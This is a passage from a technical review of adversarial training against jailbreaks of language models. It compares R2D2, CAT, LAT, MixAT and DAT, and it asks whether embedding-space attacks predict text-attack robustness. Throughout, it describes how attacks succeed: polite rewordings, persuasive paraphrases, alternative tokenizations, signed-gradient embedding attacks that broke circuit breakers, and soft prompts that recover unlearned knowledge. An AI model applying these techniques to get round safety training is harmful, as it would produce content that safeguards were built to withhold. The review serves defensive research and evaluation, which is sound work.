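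They started from Mistral 7B before any chat training, and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model other developers made from the same model. The table shows success rates on the 400 text requests in HarmBench.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no attack | about 66% | 14.2% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| GBDA | 62.8% | 0.2% |
| Human templates | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
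| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

Zephyr answered two thirds of the requests without any attack, so much of R2D2's improvement comes from learning to refuse at all. The differences within the last column are more informative. GCG succeeded less often than the plain request, so adding a suffix made R2D2 more likely to refuse. TAP, which rewords the request, succeeded more than four times as often as the plain request. Mazeika and colleagues noted that R2D2 helped least against the attacks that differ most from GCG, and suggested training on several kinds of attack.

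R2D2's training also made its refusals depend on grammar. The harmful requests in its training set are mostly short commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model refused "Tell me a story" but complied with "Could you please tell me a story?" The same polite opening also got it to comply with harmful requests, and their own models had this weakness too. Standard knowledge tests had missed how often R2D2 refuses, because researchers usually run them without chat formatting tokens, and R2D2 refuses mostly when those tokens are present.

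### The cost of each attack

GCG makes training slow because every step runs the model on 512 candidates. R2D2's five GCG steps take 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes. Xhonneux and colleagues instead take ten gradient steps on the embeddings, each with one forward and one backward pass. The result does not have to be text, so they don't need to compare candidates or round the embeddings to tokens. One attack takes 20 passes instead of 2,570, or 128 times fewer.

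Xhonneux and colleagues report a 299-fold saving in computation for the whole training, which is probably too high. They assume that R2D2 takes 2,000 training steps, while Mazeika and colleagues report 500. At their measured 1,568 seconds per step on one graphics processor, 2,000 steps would take 871 hours, but Mazeika and colleagues needed only 128 processor-hours (16 hours on eight processors). *MixAT* (2025), which combines text attacks with perturbations, estimates that training a Zephyr model costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with perturbations, a factor of about ten.

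*MixAT* also reports that using GCG suffixes for a tenth of the training examples, with only 100 GCG steps for each, raised the estimated training cost from $10.60 to $80.20 when the rest of the training stayed the same.

### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues call their method continuous adversarial training (CAT). They let each embedding shift by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length, depending on the model. Such a shift is usually far too small to turn one token into another, so it was not obvious that training a model to resist it would help against GCG, which replaces whole tokens.

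On Gemma and Zephyr, CAT lowered the success rates of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. On Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini, it lowered the average success rate, but PAIR still often succeeded.

The team also developed a variant called CAPO, which needs no harmless examples. It measures how far the refusal has gained on the harmful reply since the start of training:

h = log [p(r | e(x) + δ*) / p₀(r | x)] − log [p(y | e(x) + δ*) / p₀(y | x)]

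where p₀ is the original model's probability. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², so the training aims for a fixed gain instead of pushing the two replies apart forever. If β is 0.25, the target gain is 2, and the loss rises again once h exceeds it. This keeps the model close to the original, so it is less likely to end up refusing everything. With CAPO, Phi-3-mini resisted all three attacks on every request tested.

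Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma using CAPO without the perturbations. The model became no more robust, so the additional training on refusals does not explain the gain. With the perturbations, a single large gradient step worked about as well as the original ten.

The evidence on PAIR is inconsistent. In Xhonneux and colleagues' test, PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests to R2D2 and 10% of requests to their own Zephyr model, CAT. *MixAT* tested the public versions of both models and found nearly the reverse, 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. Both tests used only 40 requests, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a reversal this large. PAIR's results depend on which model writes the prompts and on the number of attempts allowed, so a single PAIR success rate is weak evidence about a defense.

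### Training on internal activations

An optimizer can also perturb a model's activations at a later layer instead of its embeddings. This is latent adversarial training (LAT). Let f be the part of the model before the chosen layer and g the part after it. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), the attacker chooses δ to maximize

log p(y | g(f(x) + δ)) + log(1 − p(r | g(f(x) + δ)))

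so it makes the harmful reply more probable and the refusal less probable. The model then learns the opposite, and a separate term for harmless requests, with no perturbation, preserves its other abilities. An earlier version had only pushed the model away from its correct answer, without aiming for any particular harmful reply.

A perturbation at a later layer could in principle represent a change of meaning that no small change to the embeddings would produce. In practice, results have varied between training runs. *MixAT* tested the public LAT version of Llama 3 8B and found that GCG succeeded on 0% of requests and PAIR on 20%. On a new version trained with the published code, GCG succeeded on 17.5% and PAIR on 37.5%.

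Circuit breakers also change how a model represents harmful content, but the training does not compute attacks. Hu and colleagues describe the method as remapping harmful representations to refusal states. Adaptive attacks and human attackers have often broken it, although one might expect it to work however the attacker words the request, since it acts on the harmful content and not on the prompt.

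### Combining paraphrases with perturbations

Mazeika and colleagues suggested training on several kinds of attack, which led to methods that combine them. *MixAT* has a language model paraphrase each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion techniques, such as inventing a good reason for asking. It perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase in half of the training batches and those of the original request in the other half. The perturbations of the paraphrase start from a point in embedding space that a small perturbation of the original request could not reach.

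The next table shows *MixAT*'s results for Zephyr on 40 HarmBench requests. The second-to-last column counts a request if any of seven methods worked on it, including sending the request unchanged. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests used to detect models that refuse too much.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Persuasive paraphrases | Human templates | At least one of the seven | Harmless requests answered |
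|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 65% | 45% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Perturbations only (CAT) | 5% | 42.5% | 40% | 5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 55% | 15% | 2.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 2.5% | 5% | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on perturbations and training on paraphrases protect against different attacks. Training on paraphrases nearly stopped paraphrase attacks and greatly weakened PAIR, which was not used in training, but GCG and the human templates still worked more than half the time. Training on perturbations protected well against GCG and the human templates but much less against paraphrases and PAIR. Few attacks succeeded after training on perturbed paraphrases, which left 15% of requests open to at least one method. Alternating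 between perturbations and unperturbed paraphrases left 22.5% open, a difference of only three requests.

The attacks also need to be updated as the model changes during training. When *MixAT* computed all of them in advance on the original model, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. This may be one reason training on a fixed set of prompts failed in 2023.

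### Training on natural prompts

Hu and colleagues argue that even these methods cover too little ordinary language. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to fill in a prompt that would precede a given harmful reply, a technique called inpainting. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests, kept the 16 that worked best on the model they were training, and perturbed the embeddings of those prompts during training.

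They compared DAT with earlier methods on 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. "Inpainted prompts only" is DAT without perturbations. All figures are for Llama 3 8B, and the MixAT model is the version that includes GCG.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 0.660 |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 0.464 |
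| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 0.444 |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 0.672 |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 0.456 |
| Inpainted prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 0.536 |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 0.464 |

CAT reduced GCG's success rate by about nine tenths and stopped best-of-N completely, but it hardly affected inpainting. Training on inpainted prompts alone had nearly the reverse effect, and best-of-N still had an 88% success rate. DAT protected well against both kinds of attack. On Qwen 2.5 14B, at least one attack worked on 18% of requests after DAT and on 93% after CAT.

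Hu and colleagues removed the length limit on perturbations in their versions of CAT and DAT, so that limit does not explain why CAT misses inpainted prompts. Only the number of gradient steps, 20 on Llama 3, restricted how far an embedding could move, and the optimizer could in principle have moved it far from the original request. But the optimizer follows the gradient to whatever vectors make the harmful reply probable, and the gradient does not direct it toward the vectors of a natural sentence.

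The test favors DAT in two ways. Hu and colleagues trained and tested on inpainted prompts, though with different requests, and they included no human attackers or long conversations. PAIR is a fairer test because DAT does not train on its attacks. On Llama 3, PAIR's success rate was 8% after DAT and 13% after CAT, a difference that could be chance with 100 requests. On Qwen, it was 0% after DAT and 14% after CAT, which probably isn't chance.

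The protection also makes the model less helpful. Llama 3's XSTest score fell from 0.660 to 0.464, so the model answered about 30% fewer of the harmless requests. CAT lowered the score just as much, so the inpainted prompts did not make the loss worse. Circuit breakers kept the score high, but Hu and colleagues point out that the training for circuit breakers included XSTest itself. By varying DAT's settings, they also found versions that complied with harmless requests almost as often as the original model and were still about as robust to inpainting as earlier methods.

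### Whether the prompts have to be natural

Hu and colleagues also prove a theorem about DAT. Nobody can compute the model's average loss over natural prompts that precede harmful replies, but the theorem limits how much it can differ from the average loss over the diffusion model's prompts. If losses lie between −M and M, the two averages differ by at most 2MD, where D is the average total variation distance between the natural and generated prompts. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. If M is 1 and D is 0.1, the averages differ by at most 0.2.

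Nobody has measured D. The experiment also does not quite match the theorem, because keeping the best 16 of 1,000 prompts changes the distribution of prompts the model trained on.

The choice of prompts made a large difference. When Hu and colleagues kept the 16 best prompts, the model withstood 78% of inpainting attacks, compared with 39% for the 16 worst at an equal level of compliance. A single good prompt per request gave 46%. They conclude that the prompts must be data-specific, meaning that they would naturally precede a harmful reply. But they selected each prompt for how well it worked on the model in training, not for how natural it was, so the experiment shows that effective prompts are better for training than ineffective ones.

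They also suggest that MixAT fails on inpainting because it trains on model-specific attacks such as GCG. But GCG suffixes made up only a tenth of that model's training examples, while persuasive paraphrases, which are natural language, made up 45%. MixAT more likely fails because persuasion techniques are only one way to reword a request, and inpainted prompts use many others. Hu and colleagues analyzed text similarity and found that inpainted prompts were much more varied than those from GCG or best-of-N.

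### A theory of why perturbations help

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers the first theoretical explanation of why perturbing embeddings during training helps a model resist attacks on tokens. Fu and Wang study a much simpler task than chatting. The prompt lists N pairs of inputs and outputs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), that follow a hidden rule y = w · x. It ends with a new x, and the model has to predict its y from the examples. This is called in-context learning because the model learns the rule from its prompt without changing its weights.

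A matrix W converts each x into an embedding, much as an embedding table does for a one-hot token. During training, the attacker moves the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. In the test, the attacker can change only the last few x's, which serve as an adversarial suffix.

The simplest case shows how the protection works. Let each x be a single number with variance 1, and let W multiply it by σ. With many examples in the prompt, Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model then reduces to

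prediction ≈ w · x × σ² / (σ² + ε²)

If σ is 1 and there are no perturbations in training, the last factor is 1 and the prediction is correct. If ε is 1, the factor is 1/2. The model then reacts half as strongly to the examples, so an attacker who alters them moves the prediction half as far. Even this simple model has to give up some accuracy for robustness, because its prediction is also half the correct value when nobody attacks.

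In general, the matrix W stretches different directions by different factors, σ₁ to σ_d, called its singular values. Fu and Wang prove that the error under attack is at most

C × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

where C grows with the length and strength of the attack, and σ_min is the smallest singular value. Stronger perturbations in training lower this limit, though never below the constant.

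The proof needs several assumptions. The model is a linear transformer, which leaves out the nonlinear parts of a real one, and its weights start from a particular pattern with many zeros. Training minimizes a simpler quantity that is always at least as large as the actual loss. The embeddings can't have more dimensions than the inputs, which is realistic if the inputs are one-hot tokens, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is much larger than an embedding of 4,096 numbers. The proof also gives only an upper limit on the error, and that limit can fall without the error itself falling.

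The attacker in the theory is also much weaker than a person. It can shift a few inputs a limited distance in any direction, but it can't rewrite the prompt. So the theory explains at most why CAT helps against suffixes like GCG's, and it gives no reason to expect protection against rewording.

Fu and Wang used the theory to design a new version of CAT. Very large or very small singular values of the embedding table raise the limit, so they added a penalty on the variance of these values. On Llama 2, the penalty reduced GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% and PAIR's from 13.4% to 4.6%, with little loss of answer quality. On Vicuna, both attacks became somewhat more successful, but the share of answers that a judge preferred to an older model's rose from 37% to 65%. On Llama 3.1, GCG's success rate barely changed and that share fell from 46% to 30%.

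These results only weakly support the theory. Fu and Wang gave the safety loss a weight of 0.1 in the new version, compared with 0.5 in ordinary CAT, and this difference alone could have made Vicuna more helpful and less robust. Changing the weight of the new penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect. They found this surprising and attribute it to their optimizer.

### Giving more weight to hard examples

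Ordinary CAT treats all its training attacks equally, so the model can do well on average while a few attacks still work. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose WARDEN, which gives more weight to the attacks with the highest losses. It replaces the average of the losses L with

T × log(average of exp(L / T))

where T controls how strongly the training concentrates on the hardest examples. In effect, each example gets a weight proportional to exp(L / T). If three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 4, the third gets 40% of the weight when T is 10 and 91% when T is 1. A very large T gives all three equal weight.

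The formula comes from imagining an opponent who can shift the training data toward its hardest examples, within a set distance of the original mix. The best version on Mistral 7B recalculates T at every training step. With CAPO as the base method, this reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 44% to 21%, whereas having the model learn T gradually left it at 37–39%. Giving the opponent too much freedom made the results worse, probably because the training then concentrated on too few examples.

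Some of the gains came from refusing more requests, including harmless ones. On Zephyr, the same combination reduced the average attack success rate from 23% to 12%, but the share of simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama 3 8B, one version of WARDEN with CAT stopped every attack but answered only 65% of the harmless requests, down from 100%. Another version answered all of them but reduced the average attack success rate only from 6.3% to 4.5%.

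WARDEN can only reweight attacks already in its training, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks. They tested it on plain requests, human templates, AutoDAN and GCG, but not on PAIR, TAP, paraphrases or inpainting, so their tests would not have revealed such a weakness.

### Attacks that keep the request and attacks that reword it

How well embedding perturbations protect a model depends more on whether the attack keeps the words of the original request than on whether a program or a person wrote it. CAT works very well against human templates, which, like GCG suffixes, add text around the request. PAIR, TAP and persuasive paraphrases usually rewrite the request. *MixAT* tested CAT on four models (Zephyr 7B, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5), and the results follow this division closely. The table shows attack success rates averaged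 over the four models.

| Attack | What happens to the request | No adversarial training | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human templates | Stays the same | 96% | 2% |
| AutoDAN (genetic algorithm) | Stays the same | 42% | 0% |
| GCG | Stays the same | 68% | 9% |
| Persuasive paraphrases | Changes | 63% | 28% |
| TAP | Changes | 74% | 44% |
| PAIR | Changes | 86% | 66% |

Hu and colleagues' results fit the same division. CAT stopped Best-of-N, which garbles the request but leaves it in place. Inpainting, which writes a new prompt, still worked on 88% of requests. A likely reason is that CAT perturbs the embeddings of the original request, so the model learns to refuse those words even when they are somewhat distorted. This would also protect against a template that contains the words, but not against a rewording that removes them.

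The division has exceptions. A polite opening leaves most of the request unchanged but still got past Xhonneux and colleagues' models. Fu and Wang found that CAT protected against PAIR much better than *MixAT* reported, with PAIR's success rate falling from 42% to 5% on Llama 3.1 and from 56% to 12% on Mistral. But CAT also greatly reduced the quality of both models' answers to ordinary requests, so they may have resisted PAIR partly by refusing more requests of all kinds.

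Embedding-space adversarial training protects a model against handwritten templates from the internet, even those not in its training data, but much less against a person who rewords the request after every refusal. In 2024, human red-teamers broke a model trained with latent adversarial training far more often than GCG did.

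## Prediction tests: does embedding-space robustness predict robustness to text

An embedding attack takes seconds, while a thorough test with text attacks can take half an hour per request. Developers would save a lot of computation if they could use the first in place of the second. The embedding test might give them a bound, so that any model that withstands perturbed embeddings must also withstand text. A weaker possibility is that it only ranks models correctly, with those that do best against embedding attacks also doing best against text. Reasoning alone can show how far the bound holds, but testing the ranking requires experiments.

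### What the bound covers

Let a request have n tokens with embeddings e₁, …, e_n. An embedding attack with radius ε can replace these with any vectors e₁ + δ₁, …, e_n + δ_n where each δᵢ has length at most ε. Let S be the set of all such sequences.

If a model gives no harmful answer to any sequence in S, it also gives none to any text whose embeddings lie in S, because it computes its reply from the embeddings alone. But a model that is safe on all such texts may still give harmful answers to sequences in S that no text produces.

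The proof does not cover texts outside S, and most rewordings are outside. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, "Please tell me how to make fluffy pancakes today." has ten tokens, while the rewording "How did people use to make fluffy pancakes before they had electric stoves?" has 14. Perturbing ten vectors cannot produce 14, so this rewording is not a perturbation of the request at any radius.

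A rewording of the same length lies in S only if each new token's embedding is within ε of the one it replaces. If all embeddings have length 1, two embeddings with a cosine similarity of c are √(2 − 2c) apart. Unrelated tokens, with a cosine near 0, are about 1.41 apart, and tokens with a cosine of 0.9 are still 0.45 apart. A radius of 0.1, at the upper end of what Xhonneux and colleagues used in training, would require a cosine of at least 0.995.

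Moving "please" from the start of the request to the end also changes the token in nine of the ten positions, though a reader hardly notices the difference.

A larger radius would include more texts, but current models fail at much smaller radii. In tests for *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), embedding attacks almost always succeeded against every defense unless the researchers severely restricted them. They chose a threshold of 0.00001 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.000002 for the 9B version, while 99% of the differences between tokens on a single coordinate were larger than 0.025, at least 2,500 times either threshold. So at a radius small enough for models to pass, S contains only the original request.

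With no limit, S contains every text of the same length, so a model that passed would be safe on all of them. But nearly every model fails, which shows only that some vectors work. There may be no text with the same effect, as Zhang and colleagues' attempts to round a successful vector to a token show.

### One text, many sequences of embeddings

Even the same text can lie outside S if it is tokenized differently. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but other splits can spell the same words. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Llama 3's tokenizer splits into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also in its vocabulary. Using the second split changes the embeddings at both positions.

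The number of tokens can change as well. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) use the word "revolution" and a toy vocabulary that contains its individual letters, plus "re", "ol", "ution" and the whole word. The word can then be split in nine ways, into between one and ten tokens. A text of ten such words could be split in 9¹⁰ ways, or about 3.5 billion.

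Models are trained almost entirely on standard tokenizations, yet they understand other tokenizations of the same text fairly well. When Geh and colleagues gave three models a short quiz, accuracy fell only gradually as the tokenization moved further from the standard one. Safety training carried over less well. Geh and colleagues searched for tokenizations of harmful requests that made a chosen reply more probable, changing a few tokens at a time and never altering the text. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how fully it complied. On a Llama 3 model, the retokenized requests averaged 0.28, compared with 0.07 for GCG and 0.02 for the standard tokenization. On OLMo 2, they averaged 0.21 and GCG 0.04, while on Gemma 2 GCG scored slightly higher.

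Steger and colleagues found an even larger effect on a harmless task. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on word puzzles, and it answered 94% correctly when the text was split into tokens the standard way, but only 6.1% when an attacker chose the split. Training on randomly split text raised accuracy under attack to as much as 69.6%. They also proved that, for a one-layer model, changing the split can change the output by at most a constant times √k, where k is the number of token edits. This bound depends on how many tokens change, whereas an embedding attack's radius limits how far each token's embedding moves.

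Someone typing into a chat window can't directly choose how the text is split into tokens, so this attack mainly threatens models whose weights are public. But a misspelling or an odd capital letter also changes the tokens, which may be one reason best-of-N works on so many models.

### Failed attacks and gradient masking

In practice, nobody can establish even that a model is safe on all of S, because an optimizer tries only a few hundred sequences out of infinitely many. Its success rate is therefore only a lower limit on the true worst case. The success rate of the best text attack within S is another lower limit, and either one can be higher. Suppose S contains a successful vector attack for every request and a successful text attack for 40% of them. A weak optimizer could still succeed on only 10%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that text attacks succeed at most 10% of the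 time.

Text attacks have this problem too. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that the worst behavior an evaluator finds with any set of prompts is only a lower limit on the model's worst possible behavior.

An optimizer can also fail because a defense has made the gradients useless without removing the harmful answers. This is called gradient masking. Suppose that at a distance u from the request along some line, the attacker's loss is

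5 − u + 0.1 × sin(100u)

The loss is 5 at the request and about 2 at u = 3, so the attacker should increase u. But the loss has small, steep ripples, so its slope, −1 + 10 × cos(100u), is +9 at the request. Gradient descent therefore decreases u, while someone who tried u = 3 would find the weakness. A loss that is almost flat around the request causes similar trouble, because the slope there is too small to guide the optimizer well.

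Gradient masking can make a defense look strong against both embedding attacks and GCG, because GCG also uses the model's gradients to choose its shortlist of token substitutions. Masking doesn't affect a person who rewords the request, since they don't use gradients. If masking is common among defenses, it would explain part of the gap between human and gradient attacks on defended models.

### The re-test of circuit breakers

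*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) tested its defense with an attack that freely optimized input embeddings toward an affirmative reply. The attack succeeded on 15.7% of requests to a defended Mistral 7B and 9.6% of requests to a defended Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found these low rates suspicious, because in other fields an attack without limits should always succeed. They also noticed that the attack's results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each optimization step.

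They made three changes. First, they used only the sign of the gradient. An ordinary step is proportional to the gradient, so with a gradient of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, a value moves by 0.00001. A signed step moves it by 0.1, however small the gradient is.

Schwinn and Geisler also changed the starting point. The original attack began with a row of "x" tokens, and the models often produced the target opening followed by a string of x's. The new attack began with a sentence that asked the model to follow instructions and gave a pretext for the request. Finally, they collected an answer every five steps, for a total of 20 per request, and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful.

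| Embedding attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Signed steps and new starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The original result came from a weak attack. It is less clear whether circuit breakers mask gradients. Sensitivity to the learning rate is a common sign of masking, but a poorly tuned attack on a normal model can be sensitive to it too. The table also does not separate the effect of the signed steps from that of the new starting text. That text was a small hand-crafted attack, so its wording may have contributed to the gain.

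The re-test gave early warning of a weakness that text attacks had missed. The next month, Li and colleagues published their red-teaming study, in which people often broke the defended Llama 3 but automated text attacks rarely did. However, the improved embedding attack also succeeded every time on Llama 2, Vicuna and an undefended Mistral. So it could refute the claim that circuit breakers resist unlimited embedding attacks, but it couldn't measure how much protection they still gave against text. Schwinn and Geisler recommend using such attacks as a sanity check on unusually good results.

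### Ranking models by a quick test

A test that every model fails can't rank models, but a weaker version might. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) compared three quick tests with one that takes much more compute, using 33 open models and 300 harmful requests. The quick tests were an embedding attack, a prefill attack (which supplies the start of the model's answer), and the harmful request with no attack added.

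The slow test combined six text attacks and tried every prompt they produced, including those from intermediate steps. GCG contributed 250 prompts per request, AmpleGCG (a model trained to write GCG-style suffixes) 200, human templates 112, AutoDAN 100, BEAST 40 and PAIR 25. A request counted as broken if any of the 727 prompts got an answer that two judge models both classified as harmful. The test took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on a fast graphics processor. The embedding attack took about 5 seconds and the plain request about 1, making them roughly 350 and 1,700 times faster.

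Beyer and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how well each quick test ordered the models. It is 1 when two orderings match completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Across six model families, plain requests scored highest, at 0.94. The other two tests scored 0.90 and 0.79. The 0.90 is probably the embedding attack's score, since Beyer and colleagues describe prefill attacks as generally the weakest predictor. A second measure, based on pairs of models, implies that plain requests ordered about 92% of pairs correctly and the next best test about 87%.

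Plain requests rank models well even though they rarely succeed. Most models answered fewer than 5% of them, so the ranking depends on small differences and needs many requests. If a model answers 2% of harmful requests, a test with 50 requests has a 36% chance of getting no answers, while a test with 300 has a 0.2% chance. The embedding attack ranked models better when there were fewer than 50 requests. It also predicted the text attacks' actual success rates better at any number of requests, because its own success rate varied more from model to model.

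Plain requests are a strong predictor, which suggests a simple reason for these correlations. Some developers put much more work into safety training than others, and this affects every kind of test. An embedding attack could therefore rank models correctly even if it exploited entirely different weaknesses from the text attacks.

The compute-intensive test also provides little evidence about robustness to human attackers. More than 60% of its prompts were GCG-style suffixes, and only PAIR reworded the request, using an older 13-billion-parameter model. Beyer and colleagues did not test live attackers or long conversations.

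### Models trained against embedding attacks

If safety training in general explains the correlation, the correlation might not hold for a model trained specifically against the quick test. Such a model could score well on that test without being more robust to text attacks.

In a brief check, Beyer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with CAPO, Xhonneux and colleagues' variant of continuous adversarial training (CAT), and compared four checkpoints. All three quick tests correlated strongly with the text attacks. But four checkpoints from one training run are weak evidence, because almost any measure of safety will improve along with the others as training continues. The comparison suggests that a developer might use a quick test to decide when to stop a run, but not that the test would correctly rank a CAT model against one trained another way.

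Results from Hu and colleagues suggest that embedding-space robustness might not predict robustness to text. Their CAT version of Llama 3 8B answered none of the plain requests, and the version trained on natural prompts as well as perturbations (DAT) answered 2%. CAT was slightly safer by this measure, but their full set of attacks broke CAT far more often than it broke DAT.

Hu and colleagues tested an undefended model and six defended versions of it. Across all seven, the rank correlation between the plain-request score and the share of requests broken by any attack is about 0.5. Without the undefended model, it is about 0.2, far below the 0.94 that Beyer and colleagues found. The two results aren't directly comparable, because seven models is a small sample and the set of attacks was different. Hu and colleagues also didn't publish success rates for an embedding attack on these models.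 However, CAT trains a model on this kind of attack but leaves it vulnerable to natural prompts, so an embedding test would very likely overrate its robustness too. Hu and colleagues used quick tests like those of Beyer and colleagues to choose which models to evaluate fully.

### A prediction test on unlearned models

Che and colleagues ran a similar experiment on unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a model. They applied eight methods meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B and saved several checkpoints for each, producing 65 versions of the model. They then measured how much each attack raised a version's score on a biology test. Five attacks used text, and six others, which they call tampering attacks, changed the embeddings, activations or weights.

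The more an embedding attack raised a model's score, the more the best text attack tended to raise it. This correlation was clear, although checkpoints from the same method are not independent. Text attacks predicted each other better, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, but tampering attacks still added some information. When four attacks were used to predict the effect of the best text attack, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.77 with text attacks alone and 0.83 when some of the four were tampering attacks.

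The UK AI Security Institute supplied a secret attack as a harder test. Embedding attacks predicted its success only weakly, while pruning (deleting the least important weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text predicted it fairly well. Che and colleagues then tested nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, the case closest to jailbreaking. They found no clear correlation between tampering attacks and their standard text attacks, and attribute this to the small number of models. Tampering attacks did correlate well with a commercial attack that works over several turns on the same models.

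Fine-tuning was better than perturbing embeddings for developers who want to avoid underestimating how well text attacks would do. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 unlearned models, and at least as well as the secret attack on 60. This may not hold for a new model or a new attack.

### When the attacker can supply vectors

For a model with public weights, an embedding attack is a real attack as well as a test, even if no text could produce the vectors. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) added free vectors after harmful requests to four open models. The models began an affirmative answer within an average of nine optimization steps. One set of vectors, optimized on a quarter of the requests to Llama 2, worked on up to 93.6% of the rest. Fine-tuning the model to remove its safety training had a success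 rate of 88.8% and needed four times as much memory.

Schwinn and colleagues left the request's own embeddings unchanged because they feared that altering them would damage the answer's quality. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) altered them directly and found that this did not damage the answer's quality.

If an embedding attack gets a harmful answer from an open model, the developer knows that users can get it too, whether or not a text attack would work. Resistance to embedding attacks would not make the model safe, though, since users can also fine-tune it or remove its refusal direction.

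Embedding attacks can also show whether unlearning has removed knowledge. Schwinn and colleagues took a version of Llama 2 that had been trained to forget Harry Potter and asked it 55 questions about the books. It answered 3.6% correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. Under an embedding attack, the retrained model gave the right answer at least once for 30.9% of the questions.

One objection is that an optimizer with free vectors might put the answer into the model instead of finding it there. Schwinn and colleagues avoided target replies that contained the answer. They also optimized vectors on a quarter of the questions and tested them on the rest, recovering 28.6% of the answers. The vectors could hardly have contained answers to questions they weren't optimized on, so the knowledge must have been in the model. But sampling 100 varied responses to each question without any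 attack recovered 27.8%, so repeated attempts account for much of the apparent effect.

Splitting the text into tokens differently can also recover knowledge. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, studied methods that find where a model stores a fact and change only those weights. Across five models and six methods, 38.6% of alternative tokenizations brought back the original answer. Tokenizations moderately different from the standard one worked best. If the internal activations were too similar, the change to the weights still took effect, and if they were too different, the model failed to retrieve the fact. Fine-tuning suppressed the fact more reliably across tokenizations, but it disturbed related knowledge about five times as much. Baser and colleagues therefore caution against judging such methods only on the standard tokenization.

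### Uses of the quick test

How far an embedding attack can be trusted depends on what the attacker can do and on what training the model has had.

| Use | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that users of an open model can get harmful answers | Sound | They can supply the same vectors |
| Showing that unlearned knowledge remains | Sound, if the vectors work on new questions | The vectors can't contain those answers |
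| Checking a claim of near-total robustness | Informative | An unlimited attack that fails probably needs improvement |
| Ranking models with ordinary safety training | Informative | The correlation is high, but 50 or more plain requests rank them at least as well |
| Choosing a checkpoint within one training run | Informative | Few runs have been tested |
| Comparing CAT models with other defended models | Misleading | Training can improve the test score more than robustness to rewording |
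| Showing that a chat-only model resists rewording | Misleading | Most rewordings lie outside the tested set |
| Showing that a successful text attack exists | Misleading | The vectors may correspond to no text |
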